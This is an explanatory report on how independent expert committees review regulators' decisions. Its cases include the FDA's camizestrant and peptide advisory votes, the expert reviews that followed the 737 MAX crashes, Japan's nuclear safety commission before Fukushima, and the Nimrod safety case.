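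The trial, SERENA-6, measured progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grew or the patient died. It met this endpoint easily, with a median of 16.0 months for patients who switched and 9.2 months for those who did not. But doctors normally change treatment when a scan shows that the cancer is growing, so a trial can show whether switching earlier is better only if the comparison group gets a similar drug at that point. Patients in SERENA-6's comparison group were not allowed to move to camizestrant, and only 13 percent of them got an oral drug of the same general type afterwards.

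Donaldson described a design that would have answered the question. Some patients would have switched to the new drug when the mutation appeared, and others only when scans showed growth. The researchers would then have compared how long the two groups lived.

SERENA-6 was also too small to give a precise estimate of the drug's effect on survival. Shah (2026), in *NDA 220359 Camizestrant FDA Presentation*, reported median survival of 41.2 months with camizestrant and 40.2 months without it. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates, was 0.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.3, so the drug might have reduced deaths, increased them or made no difference.

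Statisticians call a trial's chance of detecting a real effect of a given size its power. They usually aim for 80 or 90 percent, and SERENA-6 had 63 percent for survival. A standard formula for a trial with two equal groups gives the number of deaths it needs:

deaths = 4 × (1.96 + z)² / (ln HR)²

Here HR is the hazard ratio the trial is meant to detect, and z depends on the desired power (0.33 for 63 percent and 0.84 for 80 percent). The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance test. The 95 deaths recorded so far are 58 percent of the number planned for the final analysis, so the planned number is about 164. With that many deaths, the trial would have 63 percent power to detect a hazard ratio of about 0.70, or a 30 percent lower death rate.

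Raising the power to 80 percent for the same effect would have taken about 247 deaths. If the same share of patients died, AstraZeneca would have needed about 475 patients instead of 315. It screened 3,325 people to find those 315, so it would have had to screen about 5,000, which would have been expensive but feasible. If the true hazard ratio is 0.9, the trial would need about 2,800 deaths, and no company is likely to run it. Donaldson acknowledged that the FDA doesn't generally expect companies to fully power trials for survival in this disease, because patients live for years and receive many other treatments.

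FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) record that members who voted no wanted evidence on survival, and that some thought the trial had failed to compare early with later switching. The three who voted yes valued delaying the cancer's growth and perhaps postponing chemotherapy. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA oncology director, told McKenzie that the panel had become "fixated" on survival, although both sides had said the trial could not settle that question. She would have preferred a broader discussion of how to test early switching. That discussion would have been most useful in 2021, when AstraZeneca could still have changed the trial's design.

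European regulators approved camizestrant in July 2026, about six weeks before the FDA did. Stanley Lipkowitz, a committee member, had warned that later trials would copy the design without showing that early switching improved outcomes (Caffrey 2026, *FDA Approves Camizestrant for ER+, HER2– mBC With ESR1 Mutations*).

The staff's position softened between April and September, but AstraZeneca filed new analyses in between, so the change is not clear evidence of accommodation. There may be an honest disagreement about how much a delay in the cancer's growth is worth to patients. The staff's handling of the trial in 2021 is easier to criticize, because they identified the problem but dropped it when the company cancelled the call. Still, they had limited power to do more. US rules let the FDA halt a late-stage trial whose design clearly cannot meet its stated objectives, but SERENA-6 was well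 suited to measuring progression-free survival.

### What an earlier review could have changed

| Drug | What staff had accepted | Who raised the main doubt | Committee vote | What the FDA did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vascepa | Triglycerides as the endpoint, with an outcomes trial under way | Staff, after trials of other drugs failed | 9–2 against | Withdrew the agreement; approved wider use in 2019, after the outcomes trial |
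| Aduhelm | An explanation for conflicting trials, developed with the company | The agency's own statistical reviewer | 10 no and 1 uncertain on the main question | Approved it in 2021 on a different basis |
| Camizestrant | A trial they had questioned but not stopped | Staff, before the first patient was randomized | 6–3 against | Approved it in 2026 and required further studies |

All three committees judged doubts that somebody at the FDA had already written down, and none found a decisive problem that everyone inside the agency had missed. By the time they reviewed each trial, the company could no longer fix it. Thousands of patients had already taken part in the Aduhelm and camizestrant trials, and the FDA had to choose between approving a drug on weak evidence and making patients wait years for better evidence.

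A joint briefing document can present two opposing positions, so using one was not the main reason the Aduhelm review went wrong. The FDA (2026) errata for the camizestrant meeting show that the agency and AstraZeneca also shared a document, in which the staff openly disagreed with the company. A shared document works badly when the agency itself is divided and the "FDA position" comes from the officials who agree with the company.

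An earlier review would probably have helped most with camizestrant. If the staff had taken their February 2021 question to a committee, outside experts could have asked for a fair comparison between early and later switching before anyone joined the trial. AstraZeneca might have refused, since a larger trial would have cost more and taken longer. But it would have known how the committee was likely to react, and would have found it harder to say the design had been agreed.

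The best time for a committee to review Aduhelm was the summer of 2019, after the trials had ended but before the working group had settled on an explanation for their conflicting results. The committee could have recommended the third trial that Massie later asked for. The original trials had run for about three and a half years when Biogen stopped them, so a new one started in 2020 might have produced results at about the time Biogen gave up on the drug.

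Committee review at the time of the agreement would have helped less with Vascepa, because the other drugs' trials had not yet failed and the staff had already insisted on an outcomes trial. A second review at the end of 2011 would have been more useful, because two of the three failures were known by then. Amarin could have avoided preparing an application that depended on a discredited endpoint, and investors would have had an earlier warning, though patients would still have had to wait for REDUCE-IT.

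FDA guidance already allows staff to consult an advisory committee before they sign a special protocol assessment. They must then answer the company within 45 days of the committee's meeting. The agency says it needs such advice only "occasionally". The staff negotiating the plan decide whether they need help with it, just as staff decide which applications to refer.

Early review has drawbacks. The FDA generally closes these discussions to the public to protect trade secrets, so outsiders could not compare the final decision with the committee's earlier warnings. Members who endorsed a trial design would also find it harder to criticize three years later, as agency staff do. And no committee can foresee every later result, so experts who accepted triglycerides as an endpoint before ANCHOR began would have needed to meet again once the other trials failed.

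## What did expert boards add to aircraft certification after the 737 MAX crashes?

Aircraft certification had no equivalent of the reactor committee in March 2017, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Within about two months of the second crash, the FAA and its parent, the Department of Transportation, had set up three expert groups. One examined Boeing's repair, another reviewed the original approval, and the third assessed the certification system as a whole.

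### Who approved Boeing's software

Since its creation in 1958, the FAA has used delegated certification, in which a manufacturer's employees make findings of compliance on the agency's behalf. Staffing figures in Elias (2021), *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, help explain why. The FAA's certification service had about 1,350 staff to oversee some 1,600 manufacturers, and the Seattle office that mainly deals with Boeing had about 40. The FAA argues that delegating routine work lets its engineers focus on features that are new or critical to safety, but they can do this only if they know which features those are.

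The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. In both crashes, that sensor wrongly showed a high nose, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. When the pilots corrected with the electric trim switch, MCAS pushed again five seconds later.

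Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In March 2016, soon after the first test flight, Boeing made the system much more aggressive and extended it to low speeds. That September the FAA delegated approval of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that the FAA accepted Boeing's assumption that pilots would immediately trim away any heavy force on the controls, and safety analyses that Boeing had not consistently updated as MCAS changed. The draft pilots' manual no longer described MCAS, so the FAA board that approved the training did not fully know about the system. The reviewers concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and could not independently judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. According to an inspector general's audit that Elias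 summarizes, the agency first saw the full details in January 2019, after the first crash.

Boeing's engineers knew what they had changed, but the FAA engineers who might have objected did not, so the case fits neither accommodation nor a shared blind spot very well. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million criminal penalty over a charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

Delegation also lets people give in to pressure where outsiders can hardly see it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, almost 40 percent of the responding employees who made findings for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. If one of them gives in to a manager, the FAA receives a signed finding with no record of the disagreement. FAA managers sometimes gave in too. AirInsight quotes a 2020 House committee report on cases in which they overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing".

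No standing outside body reviewed any of this. Foreign regulators generally accept an FAA certificate under bilateral agreements, and an advisory committee that Congress created in 2018 deals with certification policy, not particular designs. A committee like the ACRS would at least have received the application, but it might have missed the problem if it relied on the documents, which did not properly describe the stronger MCAS. To find it, the committee would have had to ask Boeing's engineers in person what happened when a sensor failed.

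The FAA also acted alone after the first crash. In November 2018 its analysts estimated that, without new software, the MAX fleet would have about 15 crashes over its lifetime. They expected 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the agency's limit. The FAA concluded that a revised emergency procedure would contain the risk until July 2019, and it let the aircraft keep flying, but a second MAX crashed in March 2019.

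### The board that examined the repair

The FAA set up the Technical Advisory Board voluntarily, and the board began work in spring 2019. No law required the agency to consult the board or follow its advice. In December 2019, however, the FAA publicly listed the board's review of the final design documents among the steps required before the MAX could return to service. After that, it would have been awkward for the agency to go ahead without the board's agreement.

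The board's final report, *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (FAA, 2020), names twelve members. Eight worked for the FAA, two for the Volpe Center, a federal transport research laboratory, one for NASA and one for the Air Force. They included test pilots, a psychologist who studies how pilots react to surprises, and specialists in software and safety analysis. None had helped develop or certify the MAX. They worked separately from the FAA's Boeing office, and before that office had finished its own review. Because all twelve were federal employees, the open-meetings law that covers the ACRS did not apply.

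The board's separation from the first-tier review was real but limited. Two-thirds of its members worked for the agency whose approval had failed, and it reported to the executive director of the certification service, who also ran the first tier. One member came from the Seattle evaluation group that had assisted with the original certification, although he was responsible for other aircraft.

The board's members met Boeing's engineers in Seattle and flew scenarios, including those of the accidents, in the company's engineering simulator with the old and new software. They also examined the software documents, emergency checklists and training. In a hearing record from the U.S. House of Representatives (2020), the Air Force's member, Matt Kiefer, says that FAA and Boeing managers had encouraged the board to investigate thoroughly.

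The simulator sessions tested Boeing's assumption that a pilot would completely cancel each MCAS push. During development, the company's engineers and test pilots had relied on that assumption to judge repeated activations no worse than a single one. The board's pilots found that keeping control took considerable attention and repeated use of the trim switch. Two crashes had already shown this, but the finding suggests that a few hours of independent flying in 2016 might have revealed the danger.

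A better example of something the board may have caught is a missing safety analysis. Boeing had worked upwards from individual component failures, but it had no formal analysis, starting from the whole aircraft, of how the spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift), the trim system and MCAS might fail together. The board asked for one. Boeing then wrote a document explaining how its analyses fitted together, and the board accepted it. This made the safety argument more complete, but it does not seem to have changed the design.

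The spoiler analysis was one of eleven items the board wanted resolved before the MAX returned to service. Others concerned the cause of an earlier design error, the final calculations of how failures could combine, clearer checklists and the training material. The board found the changes compliant and safe on condition that Boeing and the FAA completed all eleven. They did, and the board issued its final report on 18 November 2020, the day the FAA cleared the aircraft to return.

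Eight further items could wait, and four were still open when the MAX returned to service. The board considered them broader than MCAS and noted that most also applied to older 737s, which had flown for years without trouble of this kind. One open item was a request that Boeing prioritize cockpit alerts so that pilots under heavy workload would know what to do first. Since the crews in both crashes had faced several confusing alerts at once, another board might reasonably have insisted on this before the aircraft flew again.

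The board also had to rely on Boeing for some of its evidence. The Ethiopian first officer had said that the manual trim wheel was not working, but the simulator could not reproduce the effort needed to turn it. Boeing's figures showed forces above 50 pounds in normal operation. FAA rules set no numerical limit and required only that flying not take exceptional strength. The board accepted a Boeing report as proof that the aircraft met this requirement.

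### What the first tier found for itself

The FAA's Boeing office, not the board, found the most serious new fault. Its simulator tests showed that a very rare failure in a flight control computer's processor or memory could also force the nose down. Boeing reclassified the failure as catastrophic and added software that compares the two flight control computers and stops false commands.

The board reviewed the software documents in May 2019 and reported high confidence in them, assuming that Boeing's requirements for the software were complete. The requirements were incomplete, and Boeing later changed them. The board then tested and accepted the new monitoring software.

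The Technical Advisory Board also initially accepted weaker training than the final rules required, agreeing with the FAA's training board that computer-based lessons were enough. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union then ran their own simulator trials, and the final rules required every MAX pilot to complete a session in a full flight simulator. The advisory board reviewed that session and found it acceptable.

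The board probably improved the review, but there is little clear evidence that any of its eleven items was something the FAA's staff would have missed. The board worked before the staff had finished, which protected its independence but left no completed staff position to compare with its findings.

The review also took place under unusual conditions. The FAA's own summary reports that more than 40 staff spent over 60,000 hours on it, about 30 years of full-time work for one person (FAA, 2020). The agency made every compliance finding on MCAS itself and delegated none to Boeing. Reviewers already knew which system had failed, and Congress and foreign regulators were following the review. A board reviewing a new aircraft before any accident would have to find one dangerous function among thousands of ordinary ones, while the manufacturer pressed to keep its delivery dates.

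Even so, the FAA's first-tier review seems to have fallen short again. In December 2020 the majority staff of a Senate committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the recertification. At least one FAA pilot appeared to have gone along with it. None of the board's eleven items dealt with those tests.

### Why the two other reviews reached different verdicts

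The FAA chartered the Joint Authorities Technical Review to find out how the agency had approved the flight control system. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, led 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the European Union. The FAA members had not worked on the MAX certification. The foreign members had reason to question the FAA closely, because their agencies rely on its certificates.

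The team met in person for a total of four weeks and spent two weeks reviewing certification documents held by Boeing. The FAA had told the members that it would not use their work to decide when the MAX could fly again. They could make recommendations without consensus, so nobody had to soften a criticism to get colleagues to agree.

The team followed one function, MCAS, through the files and found that Boeing never evaluated it as a complete system in the documents it gave the FAA. Boeing's analysis was scattered across so many documents that compliance was hard to assess. The team also found that some engineers in the FAA's Boeing office had limited experience with key parts of the aircraft.

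The team also criticized the rule for modified aircraft. Boeing had to show that the parts it changed and the areas those changes affected met the requirements, but it did not have to analyse every interaction across the whole aircraft. Because the FAA had followed this rule correctly, the team questioned whether complying with every regulation was enough to make a complex aircraft safe.

Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao asked the third group, a special committee of aviation and safety experts, to advise on a much broader subject, certification policy for the whole industry. In January 2020 the committee found the FAA's process generally rigorous and robust. It also found delegation appropriate and effective, and said the agency should keep it with some changes.

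Both verdicts can be right, because a certification process can work well most of the time and still fail badly on an unusual piece of software. Hart noted in his letter to the FAA that the United States had lost only one airline passenger in more than ten years. The special committee also made many of the same recommendations, such as studying how new and old systems interact, testing assumptions about pilots, and protecting delegated employees from pressure.

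The two groups disagreed more sharply about whether Boeing should have applied for a new type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. The MAX flew under an amended version of a certificate from 1967, so some of the requirements it had to meet were decades old. The special committee concluded that a new certificate would not have led to more scrutiny or a safer aircraft. Members of the joint review wanted the FAA to define when an old design can no longer meet modern safety standards and needs a new certificate.

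The special committee may be right about MCAS, because a new certificate would not by itself have stopped the FAA from delegating the software to Boeing. Its argument is weaker for cockpit alerts, where the current rules are stricter than those for the original 737.

### What Congress required in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, requires the FAA to convene a project team of federal experts whenever a company applies for a new type certificate for a large airliner. The team must include experts in engineering, human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and pilot training. Some of the experts may come from NASA, the Air Force or the Volpe Center, which also supplied members of the 2019 board. The teams' tasks, which include reviewing designs and evaluating procedures and training, closely resemble the board's.

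For new designs, the law requires the FAA to refer the project to the teams and to answer each of their recommendations in writing. But the experts do not have to come from outside the FAA, and the recommendations and answers go into the certification file rather than a public letter like those of the ACRS.

The bigger gap is that the project-team requirement, as Elias describes it, applies only to new type certificates. The MAX had an amended certificate, so the rule would not have applied to it, even though the MAX led Congress to write the rule. The law has other protections for modified aircraft, including a system safety assessment of each significant change and fines for withholding critical information from the FAA. These strengthen the first tier of review, which is still responsible for the checking.

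The law also created a temporary panel of 24 members to examine delegation and safety management at airliner manufacturers. The members included FAA and NASA staff, representatives of unions, airlines and four companies with delegated authority, and two independent engineers. A finding needed the support of 10 members and a recommendation needed 18, so any seven members could block a recommendation. If the FAA rejected a recommendation, it had to explain publicly why it disagreed. The agency named the members in January 2023, about two years late.

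The panel reported on Boeing in February 2024 and, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, made 53 recommendations. It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. It credited the company with reorganizing its delegated unit to reduce interference, but found that managers could still retaliate against its members through pay and furlough rankings. In remarks for a hearing that April, Senator Maria Cantwell said that the panel had also doubted the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing's safety management, and that Boeing had not given priority to human factors.

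On 5 January 2024, while the panel was completing its report, a door plug blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight. Much of the panel's evidence on safety culture predated the accident, but it published its warning afterwards, so the warning does not count as a catch. The panel had not reviewed that aircraft or its assembly records, and Congress had arranged for the panel to dissolve after it reported.

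### The 777-9 and the later 737s

Since the crashes, Boeing has sought approval for the 777-9, the 737 MAX 7 and the 737 MAX 10, all derivatives of older aircraft. The best-documented changes to oversight are in the first tier, at the FAA itself. In *Implementation of Aviation Safety Reform* (2021), FAA administrator Dickson told the Senate that the agency was delegating less to manufacturers and had hired 14 more human factors specialists. His opening statement did not mention technical advisory boards. In a transcript from Senator Cantwell's office (2021), he said the limits on delegation applied particularly to Boeing.

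The FAA has also slowed flight testing. Hamilton (2025), in *FAA begins to ease restrictions on Boeing*, reports that the agency normally authorizes certification flight tests in a single step but was authorizing those for the 777-9 in stages, to Boeing's frustration. This gives FAA staff more chances to stop and ask questions, but they are the same staff who deal with the company every day. The FAA can convene an expert board for a derivative aircraft, as it did in 2019, but the rule on project teams does not require it to.

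The 2020 law barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying new airliners without a modern system that ranks cockpit warnings by urgency. Boeing did not finish the MAX 7 and MAX 10 in time. In December 2022 Congress exempted them, on condition that Boeing add an improved check on the angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Whether those additions make up for the missing alerting system is a technical question that an independent board could examine, but Congress did not have to consult one before granting the exemption.

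## How do review committees lose their independence?

Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which split off from the country's Atomic Energy Commission in 1978, was a standing second-tier body that double-checked the government's safety reviews of reactors, as the law required. American aircraft certification had no such body in 2017. The prime minister appointed the commission's members with parliament's approval, and it could send recommendations to other agencies in the prime minister's name. Formally, it had at least as much standing as the ACRS.

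### A company writes the regulator's reasons

A reactor needs electricity to run its cooling pumps even after it shuts down, so a complete loss of alternating current, called a station blackout, can lead to a meltdown. In 1990 the Commission endorsed a guideline that made it unnecessary to plan for a long blackout. A working group later considered whether to revise the guideline.

In October 1992 the Commission's secretariat, then part of the government's Science and Technology Agency, wrote to the power companies. According to The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012), it asked them to "write a composition" on why nobody had to prepare for blackouts of more than 30 minutes. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, replied that reactors would be safe enough if operators ran them properly.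 Kansai Electric called the risk extremely low. The working group included TEPCO's text in its June 1993 report, and the Commission required nothing new.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off Fukushima Daiichi's outside power, and a tsunami flooded the emergency generators. Core damage began in Unit 1 about three hours later, and three reactors melted down. Haruki Madarame, who then chaired Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, apologized and said it had been inappropriate to let power companies help draft the guideline. The Commission did not release the 1993 report until July 2011.

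This goes further than accommodation, because the secretariat had apparently settled on the answer before it asked the companies for reasons.

Japan's parliament set up an independent inquiry into the accident, known as NAIIC, which heard from 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) blames "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". Its summary describes a request very like the one in the 1992 letter, but attributes it to the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the first-tier regulator, which was created only in 2001. Either the summary names the wrong agency, or regulators made the same request twice. The newspaper's account is better evidence for the 1992 letter because it rests on a dated document.

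The inquiry directs most of its criticism at NISA and TEPCO. It concluded that TEPCO failed to take precautions and that NISA and the Commission "went along". Part of the problem was that the regulators lacked expertise. They had also committed themselves to the idea that nuclear plants were safe, which made any new rule awkward, and TEPCO feared that new rules would weaken its position in lawsuits. One of the inquiry's ten members, the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi, had publicly questioned the Commission's independence in 2007, so he already had a view on the subject.

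Personal money was a smaller issue. Madarame acknowledged in 2012 that he had received 4 million yen in research donations from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which builds reactors, and said they had not affected his decisions. A ban on such donations would not have stopped the secretariat from sending its letter.

The Commission had no analysts who could write the blackout section themselves, and it did not routinely publish a working group's drafts and correspondence. Having such analysts and publishing those documents would both plausibly have helped. The working group had studied other countries' rules, and since 1988 the NRC had required American plants to show that they could survive a blackout for a set period, usually several hours. An outsider who compared TEPCO's text with the American rule would have had an obvious reason to ask why Japan had no similar rule. It is much less certain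 that such a rule would have saved Fukushima, because the plant was without power for days and the tsunami also knocked out the batteries at some units.

The inquiry obtained the evidence of collusion only by using its legal power to demand documents, after NISA had failed to answer several requests. It recommended that the Diet create a permanent committee, advised by independent experts, to supervise the regulators. In September 2012 the government replaced both NISA and the Commission with a single new regulator, which ended the double check.

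### A paid adviser with no clear job

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an investigation for the British government by the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. A flaw in the aircraft's design had made this possible for decades.

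A few years before the fire, BAE Systems prepared a safety case for the Nimrod under contract to a Ministry of Defence project team. Haddon-Cave found that the company finished with about 40 percent of the hazards still "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the ministry. The project team had also hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as its independent adviser.

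According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ never clarified what its independent role involved. It did not check whether BAE had assessed the hazards properly, and it sent an inadequately briefed representative to the meeting where the ministry was to accept the work. It later supported the sign-off without a proper basis. This is an extreme case of what Feakins and colleagues call paper safety, because the independent signature made the file look complete while adding almost no scrutiny.

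QinetiQ was independent of BAE, but it was not a second-tier body because it worked for the project team, which wanted the safety case finished. An adviser in this position may also worry about losing future contracts if it delays its customer's project.

The arrangement lacked a written remit stating which documents the adviser had to read, what it had to test and what its signature meant. Such a remit would very probably have exposed the unfinished work, since a careful reader could have counted the open hazards. It might not have prevented the fire, because somebody would still have had to assess the hot pipe correctly, and the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. Haddon-Cave recommended a much larger change, an airworthiness regulator separate from the teams that ran aircraft projects, and the ministry set one up in 2010.

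### An agency chooses its own second opinion

ReGen Biologics, a small New Jersey company, made Menaflex, a collagen implant for repairing the meniscus, the pad of cartilage in the knee. ReGen applied for FDA clearance through a route that lets a company show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, without proving from scratch that it is safe and effective. The FDA's reviewers repeatedly opposed clearance. ReGen complained to its representatives in Congress, and four of them took up its case with FDA commissioner Andrew von Eschenbach.

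The FDA convened a panel of outside experts in November 2008 to discuss Menaflex, a knee implant. In December the head of the agency's device centre cleared the implant over the objections of FDA reviewers, relying partly on the panel's discussion.

In September 2009, under new leadership, the FDA published its own review of the decision. The review found that the agency had departed from its normal procedures, mishandled the outside pressure, and kept people it saw as critical of the device out of parts of the scientific debate. The FDA also questioned how it had chosen and briefed the panel. Managers who arrange an expert panel can still cite it as independent support for a decision.

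The FDA took the device to another panel in 2010 and then announced that the agency should never have cleared it. In 2014, after ReGen had gone bankrupt, a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA had used the wrong procedure to withdraw the clearance.

The panel lacked two protections. Nobody outside the chain of command controlled its membership, and the reviewers had no guaranteed way to put their full case to it. Giving them one would have taken almost no extra work, since they had already written down their objections. The Aduhelm case gives some reason to think this second protection works, because that drug's committee did see the internal dissent. The protection wouldn't have bound the head of the device centre, but he would have found it harder to cite the panel in defence of his decision.

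The FDA can also seek a second opinion outside the committee system. In 2025 it held five "expert panels", round-table discussions that can recommend regulatory action. According to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, FDA officials say the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to these panels.

### The 2026 peptide panel

Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Some, such as insulin, are approved drugs, but wellness clinics and websites sell unapproved ones for healing injuries, sleeping better or losing weight. On 23 and 24 July 2026 the FDA's Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee met to advise whether compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines for individual patients, should be allowed to use seven of these unapproved peptides. The FDA had restricted several of them in 2023 because of safety concerns.

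Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who oversees the FDA, had called himself a "big fan" of peptides and promised to lift the restrictions on them. The organizations that had nominated the seven peptides for the approved list withdrew their nominations before the meeting, without explanation. Mondaq's *Compounded Peptides On The Loose* (2026) reports that the FDA reviewed the peptides anyway, citing public interest.

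The agency's scientists advised against all seven. They said the scientific literature did not establish the chemical identity of some of these substances, which makes it impossible to set quality standards. They found no published clinical studies in humans for certain peptides, and they warned of possible cancer growth and severe immune reactions.

Earlier versions of the committee, made up mostly of university experts, had repeatedly voted against peptides. HealthDay's *FDA Scientists Warn Against Expanded Peptide Access As Kennedy Reshapes Advisory Panel* (2026) reports that at least seven members of the new committee had ties to peptide businesses or clinics. Another was a Tennessee state senator and pharmacist whose mother, a member of Congress, had written to Kennedy asking him to relax the restrictions. Kennedy's office had nominated eight new members, six of whom had sold peptide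 products, according to New York Times reporting cited in HealthDay's *FDA Advisers Dismiss Safety Warnings, Back Four Peptide Treatments* (2026).

FDA staff raised concerns about these conflicts internally a week before the meeting, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. PBS NewsHour's *FDA advisory panel recommends easing access* (2026) reports that the agency then added several experts to the 20-member panel, including academics with no connection to the industry. The added experts were not enough to change the result, and the committee backed six of the seven.

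| Peptide | Use considered | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPC-157 | Ulcerative colitis | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| KPV | Wounds and inflammation | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| TB-500 | Wounds | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| MOTS-c | Obesity and osteoporosis | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Epitalon | Insomnia | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Semax | Reduced blood flow to the brain, migraine and facial nerve pain | 8 | 5 | 1 |

In the first vote, on BPC-157, all six members who had sold peptides voted yes, as did a compounding pharmacist and a pharmacy executive. If the six had not voted, the committee would have opposed BPC-157 by 6 to 2. The other five votes were decided by margins of two or three.

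The FDA committee's vote in favor of peptides stands out more for how the panel was formed than for going against the staff's advice. The head of the department had announced the outcome he wanted, and his office then nominated many of the members who voted for it. Semuels (2026), in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, called a vote against the staff's advice highly unusual. That may be an overstatement, since a cancer panel backed Replimune's RP1 a week later despite the agency's doubts.

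A serious argument supports the majority's position. Jessica Duncan, chief medical officer of a telehealth company, told the panel that many of her patients were already taking these substances and "getting them from the worst possible places" (NPR, *Advisers to the FDA back broad access to unapproved peptides*, 2026). A licensed pharmacy is probably safer than a website that sells vials marked "not for human consumption", and university experts who never meet such patients might give this too little weight. But FDA officials told the panel they have no authority over the state boards that mainly oversee these pharmacies, so the agency couldn't promise the safer supply the argument depends on. Brian Lee, a liver transplant physician who voted no, said BPC-157's measured effect was smaller than a typical placebo response.

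A health department spokesperson defended the panel's membership, saying that all members had passed the ethics review required of any FDA adviser and that the department had dropped candidates who could not meet the requirements. Even if that is correct, it doesn't explain why the department wanted so many people from the peptide trade instead of academics.

The FDA normally invites nominations publicly, but its regulations also let the secretary, the assistant secretary for health or the commissioner appoint members directly. This meant that an official who had already taken a side could choose the voters. A rule against voting by people who sell the type of product under review would have reversed the BPC-157 result, if the remaining members had voted the same way. That rule alone would be weak protection, because a determined secretary could find enthusiasts who own no clinic. Fixed terms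 and nominations from outside the department would be harder to get around. Political leaders can also weaken a committee without choosing any of its members, as happened when a 2025 order narrowed the ACRS's work.

### What the FDA's ethics review covers

Federal law generally bars committee members from meetings that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child. The FDA asks members to report their interests before each meeting. According to GAO, FDA staff rely on these reports and do not look at other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant.

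If a committee member has a financial conflict, the FDA can exclude the member or grant a waiver because it needs the member's expertise or considers the interest too small to matter. It must publish the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, including the size of the interest and the reasons for the waiver. The FDA can also authorize a member to take part who has no disqualifying interest but might appear partial, for instance because of a close relationship with the company. It issued 123 of these authorizations from 2018 to 2024, and its officials say ethics regulations generally forbid the agency to disclose them.

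For years the FDA published a ten-step procedure for deciding whether a committee member had a financial conflict and could still take part. It withdrew the document in 2019 to update it and had not replaced it by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress ordered new guidance. The health department agreed with the auditors that the agency should set a timetable and publish its current method in the meantime. In July the department said the peptide panel had passed the usual review, but the auditors had found four months earlier that the details of that review were unpublished.

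In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced the agency's best-known recent reform, which was to remove industry representatives from its committees wherever the law allowed. These representatives have no vote on the drug committees, and a statute requires one on some committees, including those that advise on new drugs. The change may have made the committees look more independent, but it did not address voting members who have businesses of their own.

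Patient and consumer representatives can have less visible ties. A study described in RAPS's *Patient, consumer reps at FDA adcomms increasingly hold ties* found that more of them now have connections to advocacy groups backed by drug companies. At some meetings, more than half of the representatives who attended had these connections. Such a tie is weaker than owning a clinic, and many patient groups would struggle without company money. But a consumer representative may hold the only seat reserved for the public, as on the two committees that review opioids, so their ties should be disclosed at least as fully as a cancer specialist's consulting fee.

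On 30 September 2026 the FDA announced a nationwide search for scientific members and consumer representatives, with one application portal for all its committees. BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA’s credibility* (2026) had reported in July that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, was restoring the routine use of committees. A larger pool of candidates makes it easier to find an expert without conflicts of interest, but it does not change who chooses the members.

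### Do conflict rules keep out the people who know most?

Companies seek advice from leading specialists, so a strict ban on financial ties would exclude some of the people best able to spot a flaw in a trial. For rare diseases, there may be few experts who have never worked for the sponsor or a competitor.

FDA figures give a rough idea of how often conflict-of-interest rules keep experts out of meetings. From June 2018 to September 2024, the agency's drug committees, other than the two that review opioids, issued 2,566 invitations to meetings. Members stayed away because of a possible conflict 123 times, or about 5 percent, and the agency granted 51 waivers. The share was higher on the cancer committee, at about one in 12. The true shares are probably higher, because staff may not invite experts whose ties they already know about.

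The compounding committee had the highest waiver rate of the 17, with five waivers for 82 invitations. It held only three meetings in that period, so the high rate may be due to chance, but it suggests the committee had trouble finding experts without conflicts well before Kennedy's appointments.

A 2007 law capped the FDA's use of conflict-of-interest waivers, forcing the agency to grant fewer of them. Congress lifted the cap in 2012, yet from 2015 to 2024 the FDA never granted waivers to more than about 4 percent of committee participants in a year. The committees kept working with few waivers, but the number of waivers doesn't measure whether their advice got better or worse.

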